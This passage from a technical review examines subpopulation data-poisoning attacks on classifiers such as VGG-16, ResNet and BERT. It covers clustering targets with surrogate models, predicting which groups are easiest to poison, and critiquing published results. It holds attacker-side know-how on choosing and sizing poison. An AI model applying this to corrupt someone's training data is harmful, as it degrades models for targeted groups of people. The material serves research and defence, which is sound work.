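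In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that attacks on clusters are strong because they use the model's own features. But they tested only groups defined by annotations, which they consider closer to what real attackers want. They found that a group making up 3% of the training data lost up to 80 points in the census table, where its defining attributes are inputs to the model, but only about 25 points in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They suggest that a model may not cleanly separate groups whose attributes it has to infer from pixels. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

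k-means also has a weakness as a way of finding isolated groups, which is that it always returns k clusters, whether or not there are gaps between them. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) plotted the representations of a CIFAR-10 model in two dimensions and found only vague clusters with no explicit boundaries. Many of the borders that ClusterMatch draws there probably run through continuous stretches of similar images, as the border between P and Q does in the invented example. Some collateral damage may consist of errors on images just across the border, but Jagielski and colleagues don't report where those errors fall.

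### How many clusters to use

Jagielski and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters on CIFAR-10 and found little significant difference, though they report figures only for 100. The number of clusters determines the average size of a group and therefore how much poison the attack needs.

| Number of clusters | Average training images per group | Average test images per group | Average share of all images |
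|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 200 | 2% |
| 100 | 250 | 100 | 1% |
| 200 | 125 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 63 | 25 | 0.25% |

The last column also gives the amount of poison at α = 1, relative to the clean training set, and the most that errors inside an average group could reduce overall accuracy. With too few clusters, an attack needs more poison and may visibly reduce overall accuracy. Large clusters are also more likely to mix different kinds of image, and a single wrong label would not affect them all equally.

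With too many clusters, each attack affects very few images. With 400 clusters, some had no members in the test set, so Jagielski and colleagues could not measure the damage to them. K-means also produces clusters of widely varying sizes. The small network's five worst-hit groups averaged 121 training images, about half the average cluster size when there are 100 clusters.

A common way to choose k without running any attacks is the silhouette score. For each image, it compares the average distance a to other members of its own cluster with the average distance b to members of the nearest other cluster:

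s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A silhouette score near 1 means the image is much closer to its own cluster than to the next nearest one, and a score near 0 means it lies on the border between them. In the invented example, C has a = 2.24 and b = 6.43, for a score of 0.65. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for finding systematic errors in vision models, uses silhouette scores to tune its clustering. The score measures how compact and distinct the clusters are. This should be related to how easily a model can misclassify one cluster without affecting the others, but *VISLIX* doesn't test this on poisoned models.

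### What the clusters mean to people

Some clusters have an obvious theme. In the UTKFace examples that Jagielski and colleagues print, one cluster contains mainly older White men and another mostly older women. A third consists mostly of men with beards or darker skin, and possibly some White men in dim light. The themes have exceptions, and Jagielski and colleagues say the clusters are not perfectly interpretable. The third cluster suggests that the network partly grouped faces by how dark the image was, which doesn't correspond to any demographic category.

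An attacker with a rough aim, such as making a self-driving car misread street signs, could look through the clusters for one that suits that aim and is easy to poison. The attacker would have to accept whatever else was in the cluster, and any intended targets outside it would be harder to affect.

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, measured how well clusters match human categories. They trained networks on broad classes, each made up of four ImageNet subclasses whose labels the networks never saw, and then clustered the images within each broad class. The clusters matched the subclasses only slightly better than chance when the broad classes followed a natural hierarchy, but much better when subclasses were assigned to broad classes at random. Their explanation is that a network can recognise similar subclasses by the features they share,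 but has to learn separate features for subclasses that look nothing alike. If so, ClusterMatch should find recognisable groups most easily where a single label covers very different things.

Clusters can also have a clear meaning that nobody has labelled. Nguyen and Kornblith describe earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who ran k-means on a chest X-ray network's representations and found a large cluster of patients with chest drains among the images labelled pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition. No attribute annotation marked those patients, so FeatureMatch could have found them only if someone had first thought to look for drains.

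Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same architecture three times from different random starting points. The clusters from each run matched the human categories about equally well, but the images in each cluster varied substantially from run to run. Since the surrogate and the victim are also separate training runs, the attacker's clusters probably differ from those found by clustering the victim's representations. The damage on CIFAR-10 suggests that an attack can succeed without an exact match, perhaps because the target images need only be close together in the victim model.

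People who look at the same cluster often disagree about what it shows. In Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 15 computer science students described groups of photographs on which an object recognition model made many errors. Two algorithms had found the groups by clustering representations while taking the errors into account. On average, a student's description fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs shown, compared with about 9 for a random set of misclassified photographs. Three students saw each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups and all different for 30%.

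Johnson and colleagues tested the cluster descriptions on new photographs that fitted them. Even among descriptions that had matched at least 15 of the original 20 images, only 60% identified a kind of image on which the model did at least 20 points worse. A developer who finds a suspicious cluster and wants to know which images are at risk would do better to measure accuracy on the cluster itself than to rely on a description of it.

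### Other ways of clustering

Jagielski and colleagues used k-means but say that any method that produces meaningful clusters should work. *(A)iSpy* (2026), an attack on machine learning infrastructure, still uses k-means, with 40 clusters of a pretrained model's representations. Nguyen and Kornblith chose agglomerative clustering, which starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that least increase the spread within clusters when combined. Unlike k-means, it always gives the same result for the same representations.

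Most other methods come from research on slice discovery, which helps developers find groups of images that a model handles badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes one method that learns a single centre in a region of high error and takes the nearest images as the group. Another method fits a Gaussian mixture and includes the classifier's predictions in the fit. A Gaussian mixture gives each image a probability of belonging to each cluster, and its clusters can be stretched. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also fits a Gaussian mixture, but to a model's scores for concepts that people can name, so developers can see what the images in a group have in common.

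*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the mechanism of poisoning. It runs k-means on a representation of how the training data influences the model's answer on each image, so images fall into the same cluster if the same training examples affect them in similar ways. In principle, this should identify images that would fail together if someone poisoned the training data. But the method was designed for debugging, as were the other slice discovery methods, so their results don't show whether replacing k-means in a subpopulation attack would make the attack stronger.

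Not all later attacks use clustering. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) returned to a category that people already have a name for, a single species of bird. The attacker had 20 photographs of the species, and the researchers measured success on the rest. The attack doesn't use wrong labels, and the paper presents it as suitable for groups whose images share visual features. A bird species meets that condition better than a combination of race and age, so an attacker may sometimes be able to choose a named group whose images also lie close together in the model's representation.

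## How the choice depends on the surrogate model

ClusterMatch groups images by the surrogate model's representations, but the poison's effect depends on the victim model's representations. A cluster is therefore a good target only if the images that are similar in the surrogate's representations are largely similar in the victim's too.

### What the surrogate has to get right

The surrogate needs to represent images that the victim treats alike close together, and apart from images that the victim treats differently. The two models' activations don't otherwise need to be similar. K-means uses only the distances between images, so rotating all the representations, or scaling them all by the same factor, doesn't change which clusters are best.

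A surrogate can fail by grouping images that are separate in the victim model's representation. The poison then spreads over several regions of that representation and may be too thin in each to change the victim's predictions. A surrogate can also split up images that are close together in the victim's representation. Correctly labelled images just outside the cluster then counteract the poison, as they do for attribute groups scattered among similar images. If the attack succeeds anyway, the errors extend to those images and count as collateral damage.

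In most of their experiments, Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker use the victim's architecture, which avoids much of this problem. Their VGG-16 surrogate and victim probably also started from the same downloaded ImageNet parameters, which would make their representations even more alike. But a shared starting point isn't essential. The small CIFAR-10 network was trained from scratch, and attacks on it still did heavy damage when the clusters came from a separately trained copy.

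### Which layer to cluster

Each layer of a surrogate gives a different representation, so the attacker also has to choose a layer. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by clustering the raw pixels and then the output of successive layers of the small network. In each case, they reduced the data to ten dimensions, made 100 clusters and attacked a victim with the same architecture.

| Average target damage, in percentage points | Raw pixels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 (last) |
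|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5 | 18.7 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Worst 10 | 15.7 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 28.3 | 29.7 |

The paper doesn't give the poisoning rate, but its last-layer figures equal its main results at α = 1. It also mentions six layers, though its table has only these five columns.

The worst-five average falls slightly between layers 2 and 3, from 31.3 to 30.5, although the paper says that damage rises steadily with depth in both rows. Five groups of about 120 training images should have around 240 test images between them, so this dip amounts to about two images and means little. But the rises between later layers are also small. Of the 14 points that the worst-five average gains, more than 10 come from replacing raw pixels with the first layer. The experiment is good evidence for clustering a network's representations instead of pixels, but much weaker evidence for preferring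 the last layer to an earlier one.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the representations most useful to the model are also the most useful for an attack. One likely reason is that later layers group images by class. A cluster based on raw pixels could easily contain a frog and a truck photographed against similar backgrounds. The victim model has learned to separate frogs from trucks, so poison aimed at such a cluster is divided among images that the model represents differently. Jagielski and colleagues don't report which classes the clusters contained at each layer, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

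### A surrogate with a different architecture

Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture. They clustered CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-50, another convolutional network, and attacked a VGG-16 with all its layers retrained. The table gives the damage to these transferred clusters and, in parentheses, the damage when the surrogate was also a VGG-16.

| Average target damage, in percentage points | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
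|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 16.5 (42.6) | 16.1 (73.8) | 16.6 (74.2) |
| Worst 5 | 15.9 (29.4) | 15.7 (61.6) | 16.1 (62.7) |
| Worst 10 | 15.6 (20.6) | 15.5 (51.8) | 15.9 (51.1) |

At α = 1, changing the surrogate reduced the average accuracy loss across the five worst-hit subpopulations from 61.6 points to 15.7. In a typical one of these five, the attack caused seven or eight additional test images to be misclassified, instead of about 45. Collateral damage was at most 2%. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps the attacker but isn't necessary.

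That conclusion may overstate how well the attack works. When Jagielski and colleagues clustered raw pixels, with no surrogate, the small network's five worst groups lost 18.7 points, more than VGG-16 lost with clusters from ResNet-50. The victim models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but VGG-16 was much more vulnerable than the small network when the surrogate matched the victim. The paper also doesn't report VGG-16's results when the target is a random set of images. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell how much ResNet-50's clusters contributed.

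The simplest explanation for the weaker attack is that the two architectures group images differently. Training could explain the gap equally well if Jagielski and colleagues used a downloaded ImageNet model without retraining it on CIFAR-10, because ResNet-50's representations would then reflect the distinctions that matter for ImageNet's classes. They don't report how ResNet-50 was trained. Ten dimensions may also preserve less of what matters in ResNet-50's representations than in VGG-16's.

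Quadrupling the poison changed each average by half a point at most, and none of these explanations accounts for that. If VGG-16 mixes the clusters with outside images, the attack should be weaker, but more poison should still do more damage because the share of wrong labels keeps rising. Each cluster may have a small core that VGG-16 also groups together. VGG-16 might misclassify this core even at α = 0.5, while correctly labelled neighbours keep the rest of the cluster correctly classified at every rate tested.

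The cores would then have to make up nearly the same share of every cluster, which seems unlikely. The worst group lost less than one point more than the worst ten did on average, a smaller difference than a single test image makes in a group of that size. With a matching surrogate, the same difference at α = 1 was 22 points. The uniformity might instead come from how the experiment was run or measured. Jagielski and colleagues don't discuss it, and the paper doesn't settle which explanation is right. Repeating the test with a ResNet-50 trained on the attacker's CIFAR-10 images, and then with ResNet-50 as the victim, would distinguish between some of these possibilities.

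### Groups from a general pretrained model

*(A)iSpy* describes another attack that uses a separate model to find its groups. The researchers sorted images into 40 clusters in the embedding space of a pretrained model, which they don't name, and tried to make a victim model give every image in one cluster a label of the attacker's choice. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all nine combinations, the victim gave the chosen label to 96% to 100% of the cluster's test images, and collateral damage was 0.3% to 0.7%.

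This attacker has access inside the training system, so the figures aren't comparable with those for an attacker who can only add images. The measure also differs, because the success rate counts images given one particular label, while target damage is the increase in errors of any kind.

The experiment shows that networks with different architectures can learn to misclassify a cluster that a separate model defined, with little effect on other images. A network can therefore sometimes separate another model's groups, even though VGG-16 resisted ResNet-50's clusters. But *(A)iSpy* doesn't compare its clusters with ones from the victim's own representations, so it doesn't show whether a matching surrogate would have worked better.

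### How far different vision models agree

Instead of training a surrogate, an attacker could download a general vision model such as CLIP, which was trained to match photographs with text, or DINOv2, which was trained on photographs without labels. The recent studies below compare the representations of such models with those of other networks. None of them involved poisoning, so they give only indirect evidence about whether CLIP or DINOv2 could replace a matched surrogate.

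Different models represent broad categories in fairly similar ways. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) measured how closely the similarities between classes in a model's representation follow WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. DINOv2 scored 0.85 and CLIP 0.82, about the same as ordinary image classifiers. But a target group is often only a small part of one class, and two models can both place cats closer to dogs than to trucks while grouping the cats themselves differently.

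Comparisons of individual images show larger differences. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) passed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images through ResNets and transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities among all the images in one representation match those in another. The transformers closely resembled one another, the ResNets resembled one another less closely, and similarity between the two families was low. If clusters follow the same pattern, groups found with DINOv2 would suit an attack on another transformer better than one on a convolutional network, though Sirikova and Chan didn't test VGG-16.

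Training also matters. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared models retrained on bird photographs. Two models that started from DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, had a concept similarity of 0.89. The similarity was 0.80 between a DINO model and one that started from MAE, which trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which models trained with and without labels had very similar middle layers but different final layers. The final layer worked best for Jagielski and colleagues when the surrogate matched, but it may be a poor choice when the surrogate was trained differently.

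Some of the apparent agreement between models comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA can give high scores even to unrelated representations if they have many dimensions and the sample of images is small. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle one model's items so that they no longer correspond to the other's, recalculate the score each time, and count only similarity above what shuffling produces. They applied the correction to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 images with matching text.

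CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, but the correction removed most of that trend. Agreement about each item's ten nearest neighbours still rose with ability after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this, arguing that the CKA trend may disappear because of how the correction handles the choice of the best-matching layers, so agreement about overall structure remains an open question.

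The distinction matters here because k-means depends on distances. Suppose two models each place six images, A to F, along a line.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Best two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 | {A, B, C, D} and {E, F} |
| Second model | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} |

Both models give every image the same nearest neighbour (A with B, C with D, and E with F), but the first model groups C and D with A and B, while the second groups them with E and F. An attacker who used the first model to target {A, B, C, D} would be targeting images from two separate clusters in the second. Models that match on nearest neighbours are more likely to keep very similar images together, but their clusters as a whole may still differ.

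Agreement also varies from image to image. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared six vision models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and a convolutional network. For each image x, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in each model and calculated how many of one model's neighbours also appeared in the others' lists:

agreement(x) = average over the other models of |N₀(x) ∩ N_m(x)| / 50.

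Here N₀(x) is the set of neighbours in the chosen model and N_m(x) is the set in another model. Ma and colleagues then trained a small network to predict this score from the chosen model's representation alone. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the model. On nine other datasets, the correlation for a predictor based on CLIP ranged from 0.41 to 0.66.

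Agreement between models is partly predictable, and some images keep much the same neighbours from one model to another. A pretrained surrogate might therefore find some groups that also cluster together in the victim, even if the two models agree poorly on average. Ma and colleagues scored single images and did not test whether whole clusters stay together when the model changes. If they do, keeping an architecture secret would give those groups little protection, and a developer could look for them by comparing clusters from several public models with clusters from the victim.

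## Predicting which groups are easiest to poison

An attacker with 100 clusters of auxiliary images can usually poison only one or two of them. Some clusters lose far more accuracy than others, so the attacker wants to predict which ones are vulnerable before submitting any poison. The simplest predictor is the surrogate model's confidence, which takes almost no computing but has given contradictory results on images. Model loss difference has worked much better, though only on linear classifiers.

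### Confidence

A classifier's confidence in an image is the probability that it gives to its top answer. If f_j(x) is the probability for label j, the mean confidence of a group G is

conf(G) = (1/|G|) Σ max_j f_j(x),

where the sum runs over the images in G. Three images with top probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 have a mean confidence of 0.80. A common variant uses the probability of the correct label, which is the same number for any image that the model gets right.

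Jagielski and colleagues expected low-confidence groups to be easier to attack because low confidence suggests that a group lies near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes from one class to another. A small shift in the boundary could then change the prediction for the whole group, while a high-confidence group would require a much larger shift.

They also used confidence to save computing time. Their film review experiments used BERT, a language model that is slow to retrain, so they attacked a sample of clusters with low, medium and high confidence instead of all 100. The published paper doesn't compare the damage at these levels, but a June 2020 version does, and its comparison includes images. It gives the average damage to the ten clusters with the lowest confidence and the ten with the highest. The table compares these with the ten clusters that lost the most accuracy.

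| Average target damage at α = 2, in percentage points | 10 lowest-confidence clusters | 10 highest-confidence clusters | 10 worst-hit clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 4.6 | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers retrained | 10.8 | 21.8 | 51.1 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer retrained | 6.4 | 1.0 | 29.4 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers retrained | 10.1 | 21.4 | 40.5 |

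On the small network, and on VGG-16 with only its last layer retrained, low-confidence clusters lost five or six times as much accuracy as high-confidence ones. Retraining all of VGG-16's layers reversed the pattern, with high-confidence clusters losing twice as much as low-confidence ones. The same reversal occurred with the film reviews.

Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the reversal has to do with model size. But both UTKFace rows use VGG-16 and differ only in whether training could change its last layer or all its layers, so the number of trainable parameters seems to matter more than the total number.

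The groups' accuracy before the attack fits this pattern. The June 2020 version lists accuracy after poisoning, and adding the target damage gives the accuracy before it. On CIFAR-10, the ten clusters that suffered most on VGG-16 started at about 97%, above the model's overall accuracy of 86%. The ten that suffered most on the small network started at about 66%, below its overall accuracy of 80%.

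Low-confidence groups usually contain more errors to begin with, so they have less accuracy to lose. This can't explain the reversal by itself, because it applies equally to the models on which those groups lost more. Low-confidence clusters probably also mix classes more often, since they tend to lie between classes and k-means ignores labels. Training that adjusts every layer may change a network's predictions more easily for a compact cluster of one class than for a loose mixture. The paper doesn't test this.

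Some of these results are less reliable than others. Between the June 2020 version and the published one, the reported damage to the small network's ten worst-hit clusters rose from 12.2 points to 41.8, although the groups' average size stayed the same. The gap between low and high confidence on that network may have changed too. For BERT with only its last layer retrained, the reported damage to the ten worst-hit clusters fell from 13.2 points to 3.6. The June 2020 version gives an average of 10.5 points for the low-confidence clusters, which can't be right if the worst ten lost only 3.6. The damage figures for VGG-16 are the same in both versions, so the UTKFace comparison is the best evidence for the reversal.

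To choose targets by confidence, an attacker would have to know how the developer plans to train the model. If the developer fully retrained a VGG-16, for example, an attacker who picked low-confidence clusters would have done better picking high-confidence ones.

### Measuring difficulty by the amount of poison

Rose and colleagues approached the problem from the other direction. Instead of fixing the amount of poison and measuring the damage, they fixed the damage and measured the poison. Their attack difficulty for a group is

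difficulty = |D_p| / |D|,

where D_p is the smallest set of poisoned examples that makes the victim model misclassify at least half of the group, and D is the clean training set. They chose half because, when they required the model to misclassify every member, a few outliers often determined the result.

Difficulty is the number of poisoned samples the attack needs divided by the size of the whole training set, while the poisoning rate α divides that number by the size of the group. For a group that makes up a share s of the training data, α = difficulty / s. A group that makes up 1% of the data and has a difficulty of 0.02 therefore needs α = 2.

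The victim was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. It gives each input x a score, w · x + b, and predicts the class from the score's sign. Its hinge loss on a point with label y, which is either +1 or −1, is

max(0, 1 − y(w · x + b)).

The loss is zero for points well on the correct side of the line and grows steadily the further a point is on the wrong side.

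Rose and colleagues used a stronger attack than label flipping. The attacker first builds a target model, a classifier that already makes the desired errors, and then adds poisoned points one at a time. Each new point is the one on which the current model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most, so retraining moves the victim towards the target model. This attacker chooses both the features and the label of each poisoned point and, unlike Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, knows the victim's training data.

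For each group, Rose and colleagues tried target models that misclassified between 50% and 100% of its members, and kept the attack that needed the least poison. They also calculated a lower bound on the poison needed to reach each target model. In most cases the attack used little more than the lowest of these bounds, so choosing better points would not have saved much poison, though choosing a better target model might have.

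The experiments used 1,430 artificial datasets of two-dimensional points, one for each combination of 13 distances between the classes, 11 levels of random labelling and ten random seeds. Each group consisted of the points with a negative label in one k-means cluster. In the UCI Adult census dataset, each group consisted of people earning $50,000 or less who matched on up to three attributes. Many groups needed no poison because the clean model already misclassified at least half of their members.

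| | Artificial datasets | UCI Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Groups formed | 21,908 | 4,338 |
| Groups that needed no poison | 9,591 | 1,602 |
| Groups analysed | 12,317 | 2,736 |

### What predicted difficulty

The difficulty of attacking a group depended heavily on the dataset. When the clean model was at most 70% accurate, most groups were easy to attack. In one dataset with poorly separated classes, the hardest group that Rose and colleagues illustrate took only 70 poisoned points against 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. Datasets with more accurate models had both easy and very hard groups, including the one that took almost 36%. A model's overall accuracy doesn't help an attacker choose between groups in the same dataset, however.

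Rose and colleagues tested whether four properties correlate with how hard a group is to poison: the clean model's accuracy on the group, its loss on the group, the group's size and the model loss difference. Only the model loss difference correlated strongly, both on the artificial data and on UCI Adult. Size may matter more for neural networks, since Gupta and colleagues later found that small groups defined by annotations resisted attack.

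Model loss difference measures how much worse a model must do on the clean training data in order to get the group wrong. If L(f; D) is the total loss of model f on dataset D, and f_clean is the model trained without poison, then

model loss difference = min L(f; D) − L(f_clean; D),

where the minimum is over models that misclassify at least half of the group. In practice, researchers can search only a limited set of such models, so they use the best one they find.

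A short calculation shows why this should matter. Training looks for the model with the lowest total loss. For a poisoned model f_p to replace the clean model, its loss on the clean and poisoned data together must be no higher than the clean model's:

L(f_p; D) + L(f_p; D_p) ≤ L(f_clean; D) + L(f_clean; D_p).

Rearranging gives

L(f_p; D) − L(f_clean; D) ≤ L(f_clean; D_p) − L(f_p; D_p).

The left side is the poisoned model's increase in loss on the clean data, and the right side is its decrease in loss on the poisoned points. If no single poisoned point can contribute more than M to that decrease, the attack needs at least (model loss difference) / M points. This bound ignores the small penalty an SVM adds for large weights and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which is realistic for an SVM but not guaranteed for a neural network.

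Two groups can get similar results from the clean model and still differ greatly in how hard they are to poison. In an invented example, each group has 20 members in a training set of 1,000. For simplicity, a correctly classified point has a loss of 0 and a misclassified point has a loss of 2, so M is 2. One group lies off to the side of its class, and the other lies in the middle.

| | Isolated group | Surrounded group |
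|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on the group | 100% | 100% |
| Clean loss on the group | 0 | 0 |
| Members that the best target model misclassifies | 10 | 10 |
| Outsiders that it also misclassifies | 2 | 150 |
| Model loss difference | 24 | 320 |
| Minimum number of poisoned points | 12 | 160 |
| Minimum difficulty | 0.012 | 0.16 |

The two groups have the same clean accuracy, clean loss and size, so an attacker could not use any of these to choose between them. Rose and colleagues show a similar pair in one of their artificial datasets. The clean model classified both groups perfectly, and they were about the same size and distance from the decision boundary, but attacking one took twice as much poison as attacking the other. A group can also lie close to the boundary and still be hard to attack if correctly classified points surround it.

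The choice of target model matters for the same reason. Rose and colleagues attacked one group using two target models, both of which misclassified the whole group. The attack needed 87 poisoned points to make the victim misclassify half the group when it used the target model with the lower loss on the clean data. It needed 647 with the other model, because much of the poison went into reproducing errors unrelated to the group. An attacker who chose a bad target model could easily mistake a vulnerable group for a resistant one.

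### How far these results go against confidence

Rose and colleagues excluded every group that the clean model already mostly misclassified. This makes sense because an attacker gains little by poisoning such groups, but it removes 44% of the groups in the artificial data and 37% in UCI Adult. The excluded groups have the lowest accuracy and generally the highest loss, so the confidence heuristic predicts that they are the easiest to poison. If they had been counted as having zero difficulty, clean accuracy and clean loss would probably have looked like better predictors.

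Hinge loss is also an imperfect stand-in for confidence because it is zero for every point beyond a certain distance from the boundary, so it can't distinguish a group just past that distance from one much further away. The pair of groups at similar distances is stronger evidence, because it shows that difficulty can vary when confidence hardly does. Rose and colleagues tested each property separately and say a combination of the weaker ones might still predict difficulty well.

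Model loss difference may also owe some of its correlation with attack difficulty to the choice of attack. Rose and colleagues calculated it from the same target models that they used in the attacks. According to the companion article, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, the difference in loss also governs how quickly this attack brings the victim close to its target model. The calculation above shows that every attack needs more than a certain amount of poison when the difference is large, but an attack as simple as label flipping may need far more than that minimum.

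Calculating the measure also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training several models that misclassify each group. Rose and colleagues made theirs by flipping labels. An attacker with a surrogate model could get a more direct answer by running a trial attack on each group, which would take about as much computation. A developer has the advantage of knowing the real training data, and could use the measure to decide which groups to check most carefully.

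None of these experiments used images. Rose and colleagues suggest that their conclusions may carry over if a network's representations preserve the important spatial relationships between inputs. This is most plausible for VGG-16 with only its last layer retrained, because that layer acts as a linear classifier on a fixed representation. When training can change all the layers, the network may be able to misclassify many groups with few errors elsewhere. The groups' loss differences would then be more alike, and the measure might be much less useful for choosing between them. Other researchers have scored single images for vulnerability, but Rose and colleagues warn that extending attacks on individual points to groups could exaggerate what a subpopulation attack can do.

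### Ambient positivity

Model loss difference doesn't describe vulnerable groups in terms that people can recognise. Rose and colleagues therefore looked for a more meaningful property in the census data and found one that helped in some cases. They call it ambient positivity. For a group of low earners who share some combination of attributes, it is the proportion of all people with those attributes who are high earners:

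ambient positivity = high earners with the attributes / everyone with the attributes.

If 100 people with the attributes earn $50,000 or less and 25 earn more, the ambient positivity is 25/125, or 0.2. The attacker wants the model to classify the 100 low earners as high earners. The 25 real high earners are correctly labeled, but training on them already makes that error more likely, as the poison would.

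Rose and colleagues examined a selection of groups that each made up 1% to 2% of the training set and that the clean model classified perfectly. Those with higher ambient positivity were easier to attack. But difficulty still varied widely among groups with an ambient positivity between 0.2 and 0.3, so the property is at best one of several influences.

Groups with similar descriptions may differ widely in how hard they are to poison. The clean model perfectly classified two groups of women in clerical jobs, one with the relationship status "not in family" and the other "unmarried", but the first had a difficulty of 0.07 and the second only 0.02. With 15,682 people in the training set, that is roughly 1,100 poisoned records for the first group and 300 for the second. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* describes what appears to be the same pair and gives their sizes as 1.3%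 and 1.1% of the training set. On those figures, the first group took more than five times as many poisoned records as it had members, and the second fewer than twice as many.

The article reports an even larger contrast between two other groups. Poisoning the model against people who had never married took 1,490 points, while divorced craft-repair workers took only 281. The clean model classified both groups perfectly, but the never-married group is presumably much larger, so this pair is less informative than the clerical-worker comparison.

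An attacker who chooses target groups by their attributes could therefore misjudge how easy one is to poison by looking at a similar group. A developer who finds one group hard to poison can't assume that a closely related group is equally safe.

### What worst-k results leave out

Jagielski and colleagues ranked the groups by the damage on the victim's own test set, information that an attacker doesn't have. Their worst-k averages therefore show what an attacker with perfect foresight would achieve.

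The confidence experiment gives some idea of how much an attacker would gain by knowing in advance which clusters are most vulnerable. On the fully retrained VGG-16, the ten worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters lost 51.1 points on average. Choosing the ten highest-confidence clusters would have caused an average loss of 21.8 points, and choosing the ten lowest-confidence clusters would have caused a loss of 10.8. On UTKFace, the corresponding figures were 40.5, 21.4 and 10.1. Even an attacker who knew to choose high-confidence clusters would have done only about half as much damage as the worst-ten averages suggest.

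An attacker with more time could poison each cluster in turn on a surrogate model, rank the clusters by the damage, and then attack the victim through the most vulnerable one. With 100 clusters, this would take at least 100 training runs, which is feasible for models this small. How closely the results would approach the worst-k figures depends on whether the same groups are vulnerable in two separately trained models, which the published tables don't show.

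Ranking groups by their results also exaggerates the damage when groups are small. Suppose an attack on any of 100 groups makes the model misclassify an additional 10% of that group's images in the long run, and each group has 24 test images. If the errors are independent, chance will make the worst group appear to lose about 28 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the worst five about 24, even though all the groups are equally vulnerable.

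This cannot explain the largest results. The five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters on VGG-16 lost more than 60 points at α = 1, and they were about three times as large as the groups in this example. The UTKFace results are more doubtful because its groups are much smaller.

The worst UTKFace cluster should have had about 35 test images, since it had about 40 training images and the dataset was divided into 7,000 training images and 6,054 test images. With only the last layer retrained, accuracy on the cluster fell by 22.2 points at the two lower poisoning rates and 55.6 at the highest. The June 2020 version implies that the clean model's accuracy on it was 77.8%. These percentages fit a test group of nine images, with two and five additional errors, but they fit a group of 36 equally well, with 8 and 20. Because 36 is much closer to the expected size, the percentages are not good evidence that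 the result depends on a handful of images.

The June 2020 version gives enough information to roughly estimate the size of the worst attribute group on UTKFace. It describes an attack in which 12 poisoned images caused a 40% error rate, which matches the 40-point loss for that group. It doesn't state the poisoning rate for this attack, but at α = 0.5, 1 or 2, the group would have 24, 12 or 6 training images and about 21, 10 or 5 test images. The 40-point loss would then represent between two and eight errors.

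A table of worst-k results can also mislead readers about how damage grows with the amount of poison. With all layers retrained on UTKFace, the worst cluster lost 28.6, 50.0 and 45.5 points at the three poisoning rates. In groups of about 25 test images, these losses correspond to two-sevenths, one-half and five-elevenths of the images, and no group that small has a size divisible by 7, 2 and 11. Unless the figures are averages over several runs, the worst cluster therefore changed between rates. The cluster that lost 50 points at α = 1 lost at most 45.5 at α = 2, with twice as much poison, which suggests that results for a single cluster vary considerably between training runs.

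Researchers could avoid most of these problems by choosing groups with the surrogate and then reporting the damage to those same groups on the victim. If they wanted to rank groups on the victim instead, they could use half of the test images for the ranking and the other half to measure the damage. They could also retrain the clean model from a different random starting point and calculate the "damage" as if one of the two clean models were poisoned. The worst-k average of this damage would show how large an apparent effect training variation can produce without any poison.

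## Group size, model capacity and the share of wrong labels

A group's loss of accuracy also depends on its size, the share of its labels that are wrong, and the victim model's capacity, meaning how complicated a rule the model can learn. The simplest theory of subpopulation attacks uses only the share of wrong labels. It assumes that the model learns the majority label in each group, so the attack succeeds once poisoned points make up most of the group.

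### Data as a mixture of groups

The theory began as an explanation of why neural networks memorise their training labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of distinct groups. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. If group i has the distribution D_i and makes up a share w_i of the data, the whole distribution is

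D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_kD_k.

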